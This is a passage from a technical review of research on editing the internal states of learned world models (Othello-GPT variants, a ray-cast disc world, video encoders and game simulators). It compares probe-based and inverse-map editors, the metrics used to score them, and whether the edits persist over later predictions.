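Davis and colleagues also describe a different kind of chess edit, in which Karvonen used differences between sets of activations to change a model's skill and raised its win rate. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that a simple change restored a significant fraction of its models' playing ability. A win rate is a looser test than a count of legal moves, because no rule determines which move a slightly stronger player would make.

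### Steering one game with another game's probe

In the work described so far, each probe came from the same game as the edit. Chawla, Hall and Lovato's *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on two Othello-like games at once and tested whether a probe for one game could be used to edit the board in the other. In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost trapped pieces change colour. In DelFlank, players may place a piece next to any of their own, and trapped pieces leave the board. They fitted a separate set of "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes for each game.

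In the early and late layers, the standard Othello probe's directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the NoMidFlip probe's, but only about 0.67 with the DelFlank probe's. The standard Othello probe still edited DelFlank boards almost as well as DelFlank's own probe. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shared representation of the board for both games.

Although the two directions are only moderately similar, a push along one also moves the activations along the other, by 0.67 times its length. A push 1.5 times as large would therefore have the full effect along the second direction, provided that the component perpendicular to that direction did no damage. Chawla and colleagues pushed at all eight layers with a fixed strength that they had not fully optimised, so the pushes along both probes' directions may have been strong enough to produce the right moves. Repeating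 the comparison with weaker pushes would show whether the matched probe is more efficient. The two probes' weights may also differ only because they cancel different noise, as with decoders of brain recordings.

Low similarity between probes doesn't show that a model has separate boards, either. In another experiment, the two games had identical rules but different names for the squares. The similarity between their probes was 0.03, no higher than chance. A rotation that aligned the two sets of directions raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Applying a single rotation to the activations for one game also gave nearly perfect predictions in the other, at every layer but the last.

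Chawla and colleagues also found an edit that changed the model's moves but had little effect on the board probes. Early in a game, the same moves can be legal in standard Othello and NoMidFlip, even though they lead to different boards. At the fifth layer, the researchers added a direction that distinguishes the two games. The model then favoured moves legal in NoMidFlip. The accuracy of the NoMidFlip board probes barely changed, even on squares where the two boards differ, so scoring the edit only with those probes would have made it look like a failure.

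The equivalent edit for DelFlank worked at the second and third layers but not the fifth, and it did affect the board probes. Applying it at the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy at the fifth layer from 67.1% to 77.4%, on games whose moves were legal under both sets of rules. These details may vary between models, since Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single model size.

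### Local rules or one board

Othello-GPT might predict legal moves by combining many local rules, without computing a single board that all its predictions share. For example, one rule might predict that C4 is legal after a certain pattern of nearby moves, and another might do the same for F6, each using separate evidence about the pieces in between. The edits are evidence against some versions of this explanation but don't rule out others.

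The rules of Othello are local. A move is legal if the new piece would trap opposing pieces against one of the player's own along at least one of eight lines. To test how closely the model follows this rule, Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. The squares that made the move legal had the largest effects. When a move trapped pieces along more than one line, editing only one line did not stop the model from predicting it. A model can therefore use local rules and still take the state of each square from a shared board.

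Changing one piece's colour altered the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares on average, and the model's list of moves was completely correct in at least 94% of cases. One change to the activations thus corrected the predictions for several squares, which would be unlikely if each rule relied only on its own record of past moves and the edit didn't change those records. However, the probe's direction could combine several separate records of the same piece, and pushing along it would change them all, so these results don't show whether the model uses one shared record or several.

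The best evidence for shortcuts comes from the second half of the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the model's legal moves were all correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly often towards the end. The model may be using simpler clues, since few squares remain empty and each is more likely to be legal.

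This comparison sets a strict standard for the board. If a probe is right on 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 53% of the time. But the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made each legal move possible. The probe also became less accurate towards the end of the game. Either the model doesn't compute a complete board when it doesn't need one, or it uses other information because it can't compute the board reliably.

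The board edits still worked after move 30, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several mechanisms for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and refines it later using the board. The edits show that the board directions can control the model's moves at this stage, but not how much the model relies on them in an ordinary game, because strong edits at many layers could override shortcuts that normally determine the output. A more direct test would be to remove the board information from unedited late-game positions and count the illegal moves.

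The edits also bypass the steps the model uses to work out the board from the moves. Even if an edited board always led to the right moves, the model could be working out the board with local rules that are correct in most games but fail on unusual sequences. The compression test of Vafa and colleagues gives better evidence of a consistent board, and their model trained on synthetic Othello games did well on it.

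## Changing the environment while keeping the model fixed

Edits have worked far better on Othello boards than in video models. The difference could come from the worlds themselves, but the studies also used different architectures, training methods and scores. Brodjian and colleagues held these as constant as they could. They trained the same transformer separately in ten environments, varied the rules or what the observations show, and tested whether an edit can set the variables that a probe can decode. Decodability was a poor guide to whether edits would work, and edits failed most completely in the only environment with a perfect probe score.

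### One transformer in ten environments

Each model has eight transformer blocks and about 25 million parameters, and was trained for 780,000 steps on 18 million sequences. The models differ only in their input and output layers and the matching loss. The Othello models read moves as tokens and output a probability for each possible next move, while the others read frames as lists of numbers and output the next frame. All of them closed at least 99% of the gap between a constant guess and the best possible predictor, so a failed edit can't be due to a weak model.

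The four Othello games combine two rules for placing a piece with two rules for whether trapped pieces flip. In the standard game, an average move flips 2.2 pieces. Under adjacent placement, a player may put a piece next to any of their own, including diagonally, without trapping anything. Trapped pieces still flip, but an average move flips only 0.27. The other two games use the same placement rules without flipping. An edit changes the colour of one piece after 20 moves. The reference is the set of legal moves on the edited board under that game's placement rule.

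Rayworld is a flat world in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed for 40 frames without touching. An observer looks into a trapezoidal area and casts 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 or 0.8), or zero if it hits neither, so a frame is a single row of 128 pixels. A frame shows depth only indirectly, through the number of rays a disc covers. The dimensions that Brodjian and colleagues give imply that a disc covers about 37 rays at the front of the area and 11 at the back. The state consists of each disc's position and velocity, eight numbers in total. An edit moves one disc to a random free place and leaves both velocities unchanged. Other versions use fewer rays and larger discs, or hide a disc for up to 12 frames.

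For each environment, the researchers ran the three editors on 1,000 edit cases at a range of layers. They also varied the step size for the two probe-based editors. As before, success means an Edit Index of at least +0.4 and an Edit Fidelity of at least 0.25. The first two columns of numbers show the skill of linear probes, and the last three show each editor's best Edit Index.

| Environment | Probe on raw input | Probe on the model | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
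|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.329 | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

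All three editors succeeded in standard Othello. The probe-based editors failed in every other setting in the table. The inverse map also succeeded with adjacent placement and flips, and in every version of Rayworld.

Within Othello, subtracting the raw-input baseline from the probe's skill makes it a better guide to whether edits succeed. The model adds 0.18 in the standard game, 0.06 with adjacent placement and flips, and nothing in the two games without flips, which fits the order of the pseudoinverse scores. But the model adds much more, 0.57, in the 128-ray Rayworld, where the edit fails. An untrained network is a misleading baseline even within Othello. With adjacent placement and no flips, training raised the linear probe's skill from 0.581 to 0.988, slightly more than in the standard game, yet no editor succeeded.

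### Boards that the move list already reveals

Without flips, a piece keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so the list of moves reveals almost the whole board and a probe can recover it with little computation by the model. For the standard game, Garg found that assigning each piece the colour of the player who placed it, and ignoring flips, got 81% of squares right. A linear probe on Othello-GPT got 99%, so the model had computed most of the effects of flipping.

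With standard placement and no flips, a piece's cell determines its colour, so the training games are consistent with two rules. In one, a player must trap pieces of the opposite colour, and in the other, only the pattern of full cells matters. The rules differ only on boards like the edited ones, which never occur in training, so the model can't learn from the data which rule is right. The failure of all three editors therefore reflects the training data more than any weakness in the editors.

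The failure with adjacent placement and no flips is harder to explain. Legal moves there depend on who owns each piece, so the model needs the colours in some form. The ordinary inverse map, fitted to positions from whole games, scored −0.03, but it scored +0.86 when Brodjian and colleagues refitted it using only step 20, where the edits take place. The model therefore has activations that produce the edited board's moves. Probes fitted only at step 20 still failed. The refitted map also worked at nearby even steps (+0.73 at step 22) but failed at odd ones (−0.27 at step 21), when the other player is about to move.

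One possible reason is that the ordinary map computes whose turn it is from the number of pieces of each colour. Without flips or passes, these counts are equal after an even number of moves and differ by one after an odd number. Recolouring one piece at step 20 makes them differ by two, so the map may write the right board with the wrong turn. Results from edits that recoloured one piece of each colour, which keeps the counts equal, fit this explanation. The ordinary map scored +0.88 when these edits led to boards a real game could reach. On boards that no game could reach, it scored +0.65 but damaged the rest of the prediction (an Edit Fidelity of 0.08), so piece counts can't be the whole explanation.

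Adjacent placement doesn't always prevent steering with a probe. Chawla and colleagues steered successfully with one in DelFlank, which has a similar placement rule, although their models and edits differed in several ways. For example, they made edits at all eight layers. That alone probably doesn't explain their success, because gradient steering also makes edits at several layers and scored −0.06 with adjacent placement and flips.

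### Discs that stay where they were

In Rayworld, a full pseudoinverse step makes the probe output the target value but hardly changes the predicted frame. Brodjian and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.1 to 175 at every layer, and none moved the disc.

To test whether the frames reveal position too coarsely for the model to learn it, the researchers shaded each disc like a dome, so that any small movement changed the brightness of every ray it covered. Training then raised the linear probe's skill from 0.615 to 0.962, but the pseudoinverse edit still scored −0.09. In another version, five observers around the arena contributed to each frame. Linear and nonlinear probes both exceeded 0.97, and the edit scored +0.02. The form of the output doesn't explain the failure either, because the probe-based editors also failed on the version that predicts whole frames as tokens.

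The inverse map shows that activations for the moved disc exist and that an editor can write them, even though the map explains only 34% of the variance in the activations at the layer where it edits best. It fits best at the embedding, with an R² of 0.74, but its Edit Index there is −0.23. Much of the variance in the later layers presumably has little effect on the next frame, so an editor can get that variance wrong without harm.

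Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations at each layer directly to the model's output layer to find out what the map writes. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block, and most of the frame appeared after the fifth. The map's Edit Index first passed +0.4 after the third block and levelled off around the fifth. They conclude that the map succeeds by writing an approximation of this partly drawn frame.

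They also suggest that the early layers make a drawing by shifting recent frames, the shortcut mentioned earlier, and that the later layers refine it. Consistent with this, replacing only the last frame of the history with one from the edited world gave an Edit Index of −0.09, replacing two gave +0.36, and replacing three gave +0.63. The model can therefore predict the new path from a few recent frames. It could still represent position along a curve in its activations. A linear probe would fail on such a curve while the inverse map would still work, although gradient steering through a nonlinear probe might have been expected to follow it.

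A further control makes the inverse map's success less impressive. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network of the same size to draw frames directly from the simulator's state, without the transformer. Its frames scored about the same as the inverse map's, with an Edit Index of +0.61 versus +0.59 and an Edit Fidelity of 0.66 for both. At the later layers, the inverse map may therefore do most of the drawing and leave little for the transformer to add. The transformer's ordinary predictions are much more precise, with an error about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum, compared with about ten times for the control network. In an application that pairs a simulator with a generative model, the edited frames should ideally be that precise too.

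### Where in the network edits work

The next table gives the nonlinear probe's skill and the inverse map's Edit Index at several depths, with its Edit Fidelity in parentheses. Row 0 is the embedding, before the first block.

| Blocks completed | Othello: probe | Othello: inverse map | Rayworld: probe | Rayworld: inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.346 | −0.23 (−1.07) | 0.940 | −0.23 (0.25) |
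| 2 | 0.879 | −0.03 (−0.64) | 0.968 | +0.29 (0.54) |
| 4 | 0.952 | +0.57 (0.51) | 0.970 | +0.54 (0.67) |
| 5 | 0.966 | +0.81 (0.62) | 0.971 | +0.57 (0.66) |
| 6 | 0.974 | +0.39 (−0.21) | 0.972 | +0.59 (0.66) |
| 8 | 0.976 | +0.16 (−2.08) | 0.973 | +0.55 (0.60) |

In standard Othello, the probe improves up to the last layer, but the inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth blocks. At every other depth, it makes the prediction worse than no edit. Brodjian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote the map's activations for the unchanged board into the model, which should have had no effect. The error stayed low after the fourth and fifth blocks and rose substantially elsewhere.

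They think the model assembles the board in its early blocks, holds it briefly in the middle, and then works out the legal moves. To check this, they stopped the later blocks from attending to earlier moves. Doing this from the seventh block onwards raised the loss by only 0.013 nats, on a total of about 2.03. Starting at the sixth block raised it by 0.076, and starting at the fifth or earlier raised it by at least 0.258. By about the end of the fifth block, then, the model has collected nearly everything it needs from the history. If a board is written in before that point, the blocks after it still read the old moves, and if it is written in later, it lacks details that the final blocks have since added.

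A high probe score doesn't show that a model has this stage. Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer Othello model, which is too shallow for separate stages of this kind.

Rayworld has no comparable bottleneck. The inverse map improves the prediction at every depth and succeeds from the third block onwards, while the pseudoinverse edit fails throughout. Brodjian and colleagues attribute the contrast with Othello to differences between the tasks. In Othello, computing the board once and using it for every prediction is useful because the board is a complicated function of the moves and determines what is legal. In Rayworld, the frames already show most of what the model needs, and the discs move in straight lines.

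### Sorting positions into bins

An Othello probe chooses between categories, while the Rayworld probes predict numbers. To see whether this matters, Brodjian and colleagues divided the discs' positions into bins and trained new probes to predict the bin. In the most successful version, all positions that light the same rays share a bin, so each bin groups positions where a disc looks the same. They compared these appearance bins with evenly spaced grids on the same 8-ray model.

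| What the probe predicts | Linear Probe Skill | Pseudoinverse | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, as numbers | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Position rounded to the centre of its appearance bin, as numbers | 0.959 | +0.29 | −0.05 |
| 6 × 5 grid | 0.466 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| 16 × 8 grid | 0.156 | −0.05 | +0.39 |
| 30 appearance bins | 0.893 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

The finer grid was the hardest to decode, yet gradient steering worked much better with it than with numerical positions. Rounding the positions made them easier to decode but didn't help gradient steering, so the benefit comes from treating the bins as categories. Categories may be easier to steer because a probe with a separate output for each bin can learn a different pattern for each one, whereas a numerical probe must represent every position with the same few outputs.

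Only gradient steering with appearance bins met both success thresholds. The pseudoinverse edit reached +0.44, but its Edit Fidelity was only 0.11. The appearance bins are also closest to the frame itself, so their success is stronger evidence that the model represents what it will draw than that it represents where the disc is.

The benefit of bins varies with the number of rays. With 128 rays and 3,736 bins, the linear probe's skill was only 0.261, and gradient steering's score rose from −0.10 to +0.31, still below the threshold. With 5 rays and 14 bins, both probe-based editors succeeded, scoring +0.51 and +0.60. Fewer rays also mean fewer bins, so these results can't separate the effect of a coarser view from the effect of a simpler target.

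### Predicting from an unknown viewpoint

If prediction in Rayworld doesn't require the discs' positions, a task that does require them should make the positions easier to edit. Brodjian and colleagues derived such a task from the theory of causal states. Two arrangements of discs that always look the same from one fixed viewpoint can share a causal state, but they may look different from the side. A model that isn't given the next viewpoint in advance therefore has to distinguish the two arrangements.

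In the new task, each frame comes from a different viewpoint. The model reads a frame at one position in the sequence, then reads the next viewpoint at the following position and predicts what the observer will see from there. In the one-step version, the predicting position can attend only to the frame position just before it, so that frame position must hold everything needed to draw the discs from any angle. In the full-history version, the predicting position can attend to every earlier position. The table gives the Edit Index for continuous positions, with Edit Fidelity in parentheses.

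| Model | Pseudoinverse | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) |
| 8 rays, unknown viewpoint, one step | +0.55 (0.41) | +0.42 (0.37) |
| 8 rays, unknown viewpoint, full history | −0.79 (0.00) | −0.61 (0.01) |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| 128 rays, unknown viewpoint, one step | +0.20 (0.14) | +0.14 (0.15) |

Both probe-based editors went from failure to success with 8 rays, as the theory had predicted. With 128 rays, the scores rose but stayed below the thresholds. The five-observer version described above had no such effect, which also fits the theory. Its viewpoints never change, so the model doesn't have to prepare for a view it hasn't seen.

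However, the successful version differs from ordinary Rayworld in two ways. The viewpoint is unknown, and the whole prediction has to pass through the one position that the researchers edit. This restriction alone could make edits more effective, because the model can no longer use the unedited history. The full-history version removes the restriction, and its low scores may mean only that the model used the other positions instead of the edited one. The table doesn't include a model with a fixed viewpoint and the same one-step restriction, which would show how much the unknown viewpoint contributes.

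The inverse map also behaved differently here. It worked only when the researchers wrote it at several layers at once, which gave a score of +0.84. The predicting position reads the frame position at every layer, so writing at one layer may leave too much of the old state at the others.

Brodjian and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to an agent's actions. A model that must predict the results of many possible actions has to keep any distinction that one of those actions could reveal. Their appendix specifies the limit of the theory more carefully: as more inputs are allowed, the causal state moves towards the probability of each possible simulator state given the history. These probabilities are the belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers.

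### Probes that favour quiet directions

The pseudoinverse edit may have failed in Rayworld partly because of how the researchers fitted the probe. They fitted the linear position probes by ordinary least squares and mentioned no penalty on large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that such probes can decode a variable well and still be almost useless for editing.

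Their argument considers one principal direction of the activations at a time. If the activations have variance σ² along that direction and covariance c with the target, a probe fitted to n examples gives the direction the weight

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where λ is the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary can then get a large weight, even if it has almost no relation to the target.

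For example, suppose one direction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so a pseudoinverse edit goes almost entirely into the second direction. An edit that changes the probe's output by 1 moves the activation only 0.005 along the first direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01, and an edit that changes the output by the same amount moves the activation 2.1 along the first direction.

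Emneby and colleagues tested this on the Mess3 transformer from the belief-state study. Edits with the least-squares probe left an average squared error of 0.214 in the predicted probabilities, compared with 0.002 for the best ridge probe. Yet the least-squares probe decoded beliefs more accurately than the ridge probe, even on held-out data, so choosing a probe by held-out accuracy, as is usual, would have led to the worse one for editing. The experiment also partly answers a question that the original study left open, since changing the represented belief does change the model's predictions.

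They found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B. For a person's name, they replaced the activation along a probe's direction with its value for someone born in another decade, then measured the error in the predicted decade. Editing along the least-squares probe's direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the results of edits reduced it to 6.4. This time the problem was also visible in held-out data, where the least-squares probe's error was 0.38, compared with 0.05 on its training data. In both experiments, the researchers chose the ridge penalty by how well the edits worked, which gave the ridge probe some advantage.

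It is uncertain whether a penalty would make the Rayworld edits work. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target. Brodjian and colleagues tested a closely related direction, the encoding pattern described earlier, and it failed even when they wrote it at every later layer. Gradient steering, which uses a different kind of probe, also failed. Least-squares probes did work in one version of Rayworld, the viewpoint experiment.

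But an intermediate penalty worked best in Emneby and colleagues' experiments, and nobody has tried one in Rayworld. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes a similar approach for concepts in language models, comparing directions that range from a probe's weights to the difference between class averages. Testing such a range in Rayworld would help show whether the model lacks a linear direction for position or the researchers' probes missed it.

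The fitting method also complicates the comparison between environments. The linear probes for Othello boards and for bins used gradient descent on a classification loss, while those for positions used least squares. This difference could explain some of the pseudoinverse editor's improvement with bins, but not the improvement in gradient steering, because its nonlinear probes used gradient descent for both positions and bins.

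### Repeated training and unreachable boards

The main scores come from one trained model per environment. Brodjian and colleagues trained two more models for each environment and compared all three after 512,000 steps. Probe Skill had a standard deviation of at most 0.004, and the Edit Index of successful editors varied by less than 0.04. The scores of some unsuccessful editors varied more. The score of +0.35 for adjacent placement with flips had a standard deviation of 0.25, mostly because the selection rule chose different settings for different models. That score should count as a failure to edit reliably, and its exact value means little.

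Many edited Othello boards could never occur in a game, which might affect the scores. In the standard game this made little difference, with pseudoinverse scores of +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones. With adjacent placement and flips, the inverse map did better on reachable boards (+0.78 against +0.61). Without flips, recolouring a single piece always gives an unreachable board, which makes the main comparison between games with and without flips less fair. Recolouring two pieces can give a reachable board, so those edits allow a fairer test. With adjacent placement and no flips, the two probe-based editors still failed on reachable boards, scoring −0.04 and −0.94.

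All the models share the same architecture and depth. Recurrent or diffusion models may store state differently, and even a deeper transformer might have more room for a bottleneck like the one in Othello. The environments also differ in difficulty, which could affect editability independently of how a model represents the state.

### Rewriting the history

The scores so far measure only the next prediction, but a simulator would also carry the edited state forward. In 32 Rayworld cases, a single write with the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after. The transformer rereads the history at each step, and only the newest frame shows the disc in its new place. All the other frames show it on its old path, so the prediction returns to that path.

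To make an edit last, Brodjian and colleagues also changed the earlier frames. They ran the simulator backwards from the edited state to find where the disc would have been in each one. They then rebuilt the history one frame at a time. At each step they wrote the corresponding simulator state into the model with the inverse map and used the model's prediction as the next frame.

In the examples they show, the disc then stayed on its new path through a 15-step rollout. They give no Edit Index for these rollouts, and the rebuilt frames drift from the correct ones, so errors may accumulate over longer periods. The method also requires running the world backwards, which is easy for discs moving in straight lines but impossible when different pasts lead to the same present. A recurrent model, which carries its state forward from one step to the next, might not need a new history.

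## Edits in video encoders and learned game simulators, and how long they last

In the disc world of Brodjian and colleagues, an edit changed the next frame, but its effect had largely disappeared by the following frame. Using an edited model as a simulator requires edits that last longer. Several recent studies have tested how long edits last in models of games and simple physics. Others have edited video encoders, which don't generate frames, so the researchers could judge an edit only with another readout.

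### Steering an encoder that generates no frames

A video encoder turns a clip into activations for use in other tasks, such as classification. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph et al., 2026) combined probes with ablations to study such models. It found that the direction of motion took up 40 to 80 dimensions of the activations, according to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026). An edit along a single probe direction would probably change only a small part of how the encoder represents the direction of motion.

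Alam tried to steer judgements of physical plausibility in VideoMAE, a 12-layer encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of a video. The test clips came from IntPhys, and half of them showed impossible events. At each layer, Alam trained a logistic regression on the activations, averaged over all tokens, to separate possible clips from impossible ones. Accuracy was highest at layer 5 (70.1%), but it was already 69.8% at layer 0.

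To steer the model, Alam scaled the probe's weight vector w to length one, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to every token at layer 5. Without an edit, the probe gave the clips an average probability of 0.595 of being impossible. This rose to 1.000 with α = 5 and fell to about 0 with α = −5.

But Alam scored these edits with the same probe at the same layer. The edit changes the probe's score by α‖w‖ for every clip, where ‖w‖ is the length of w before scaling. As with a full pseudoinverse step, this change follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about the model.

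Alam also added the vector at other layers and measured the effect with the probe at layer 5. Edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 and earlier. However, the model computes layer 5 before those layers, so these edits could not have changed the probe's output, whatever the later layers do. Edits at layers 0 to 4 are a little more informative, because they made the probe classify every test clip as impossible after further layers had processed the activations. But each layer adds its output to a running sum, so part of a large added vector will usually remain at layer 5.

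A stronger test would apply a separately fitted probe at a later layer to the edited clips. Alam's probes reached 66% at layer 11, so they could detect some effect there. If the probe's output changed more than it did after an edit of the same size in a random direction, the later layers would have responded to the edit's direction and not just its size.

The same test could check for side effects. Alam found a 90.0° angle between the plausibility and left–right motion directions, and concluded that the model encodes the two separately. But two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of 90°, so the angle doesn't show that later layers process them separately.

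These tests would all stay within probe space. They can show whether an edit reaches later layers and changes the readings that a downstream program would use, but not what the model would draw. Alam suggests connecting the edited activations to VideoMAE's decoder, which fills in hidden patches during training. A researcher could then check whether the decoder draws an impossible event.

### Measuring change instead of the correct frame

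IRIS and DIAMOND, the two game models that Zhang studied, do generate frames. Linear probes on these models located the ball more accurately in Pong (R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND) than in Breakout, perhaps because Pong has no bricks and fewer objects. In Breakout, the probes read the ball's height much less accurately (R² of 0.58 for IRIS and 0.57 for DIAMOND) than its horizontal position.

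Zhang edited IRIS on Breakout by moving its layer 5 activations along a probe's direction. Zhang then measured how much each edit changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The divergence increased with the size of the edit, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its height and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

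The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction could give the same result. The divergence can't be negative and is zero without an edit, so it grows in proportion to α² for small edits along almost any direction that affects the output. If α is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97.

The size of the change is more informative. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. If Zhang measured it in nats, a divergence of 0.002 means no event's probability changed by more than about 3 percentage points. If the figure is an average over a frame's 16 tokens and only one changed, the limit for that token is about 13 points. By comparison, replacing the input token that covers the score and part of the bricks gave a divergence of more than 1.0.

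Edits to the paddle's position in IRIS had 16 times the effect of edits to the ball's, and Zhang suggests that the model therefore relies more on the paddle. But the same α doesn't correspond to the same movement of both objects, because an edit changes a probe's reading by α‖w‖ and the two probes have different weights.

More importantly, the edit may have changed the wrong thing, since blurring the ball or disturbing the bricks would also raise the divergence. To find out whether the edit moved the ball, a researcher would have to turn the predicted tokens into a frame, locate the ball and compare its position with the requested one.

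### One edit followed by eight unedited steps

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored edits by what the generated frames showed at the moment of the edit and afterwards. It tested three models that store the past differently. DIAMOND generates each frame from the previous four. DreamerV3 carries a recurrent state from one step to the next. STORM compresses each frame into a code and uses a transformer to predict the next code from earlier ones.

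They trained each model on three tasks: Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They had also planned to use Breakout, but a detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. (The STORM model came from an interrupted training run.) When the ball is missing from the frames, they can't check whether an edit moved it.

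These edits are meant to correct the model's mistakes rather than create a new world state. Each run begins with real frames. The model then generates four frames by itself and may drift from the real game. The researchers edit its activations once, while it generates the next frame, and then let it generate eight more. They compare this run with an unedited one that has the same actions and random noise.

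Let q(h) be the quality of the frame h steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Crafter, it is the accuracy of the tiles. In Cartpole, it is the overlap between the generated cart and pole and the real ones. In CoinRun, it is the accuracy of the platforms and empty spaces. The two main scores are

immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = the average of q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) over h = 1, …, 8.

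Yao and colleagues averaged these over 229 moments from 133 episodes and levels, with three random seeds for each.

The reference condition replaces the model's activations with those the model computes from real observations. In DIAMOND, the new activations come from real frames up to the one before the edit. In DreamerV3 and STORM, they also include information from the real frame that the model is about to predict, so the substitution gives the model part of the answer.

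They also tested ten fitted editors, two of them based on probes. The *inverse probe* uses the pseudoinverse edit described earlier, and the *normalized probe* combines the probe's directions after scaling them to the same length. Both receive a description of the real frame at the moment of the edit, but not the activations computed from it. Each table cell gives the immediate gain, then the sustained gain, in points.

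| Model and task | Substitution | Inverse probe | Normalized probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 / 10.76 | 0.89 / 0.21 | −0.23 / −1.06 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 / 9.01 | 0.16 / −0.13 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 / 4.14 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 3.05 / 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 / 1.24 | 0.28 / 0.19 | −0.01 / 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 / 0.92 | −0.16 / −0.03 | 0.19 / 0.54 |
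| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 / 1.20 | 0.03 / −0.07 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 / 3.62 | 2.17 / 2.06 | 0.62 / 1.44 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 / 8.90 | −0.28 / 0.02 | −0.03 / 0.21 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 / 3.35 | 0.03 / −0.05 | 0.71 / 0.44 |

The substitution improved later predictions in all nine combinations, so activations at the edited layer can produce a lasting correction. The size of the improvement also depends on how many errors there are to correct. On the CoinRun levels used for development, DreamerV3's unedited frames already scored about 94, which left little room for improvement.

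The probe-based editors usually recovered only a small part of this gain. For DIAMOND on Crafter, even the inverse probe's 0.89 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.75 to 4.31. But STORM's inverse probe on Crafter and DIAMOND's normalized probe on CoinRun each achieved more than half of the substitution's sustained gain.

### Why most of the probe edits failed

Some edits were probably too small. For DreamerV3 on Cartpole, the inverse probe's edits averaged 1.17 in length, compared with 18.74 for the substitution. When Yao and colleagues shrank the substitution for DIAMOND on Crafter to the size of another editor's edits, its sustained gain fell from 10.76 points to 0.48.

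Edits can also fail because they push the activations in the wrong direction. This happened with the normalized probe for DIAMOND on Crafter. Its edits produced no improvement, although they were slightly larger than the full substitution's, with an average length of 115 compared with 107.

A shortage of data may partly explain this. Yao and colleagues fitted the Crafter probes on only 15 moments, while the edited layer of DIAMOND has 262,144 activations. They chose the strength of each edit on separate validation data, where the normalized probe had a sustained gain of 4.63 points. On the test data, its sustained gain was −1.06 points. Across all ten editors, the sustained gain was lower on the test data in 68 of 90 cases, and in 25 of those it changed from positive to negative. The probes' small, fixed ridge penalty may have made the problem worse, since weakly penalized probes can put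 most of an edit into directions along which the activations barely vary.

On Cartpole with DreamerV3, three of the ten editors had a larger sustained gain than the substitution. None did in any other combination. The best of the three by far was LoReFT, whose sustained gain was 3.22 points, compared with 0.92 for the substitution. LoReFT is a method from language-model fine-tuning that learns a small subspace and a rule for changing the activations within it.

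A further control suggests why. Yao and colleagues gave the editors the model's own predicted frame as the target, which amounts to requesting no change. LoReFT still gained 3.22 points in DreamerV3, apparently because it had learned a general correction for the model's errors. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could set the state to a requested value. The two most successful probe edits did depend on the request. With the no-change target, the sustained gain fell from 2.06 to 0.31 for the inverse probe in STORM and from 2.25 to −1.11 for the normalized probe in DIAMOND.

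### Corrections that fade

In one CoinRun example, the substitution raised the accuracy of STORM's terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, lower than before the edit. Measuring the remaining benefit requires a comparison with the unedited run, which had fallen to 61.3% by then. The edited run was still 8.7 points more accurate, about a third of the original 24.2-point gain.

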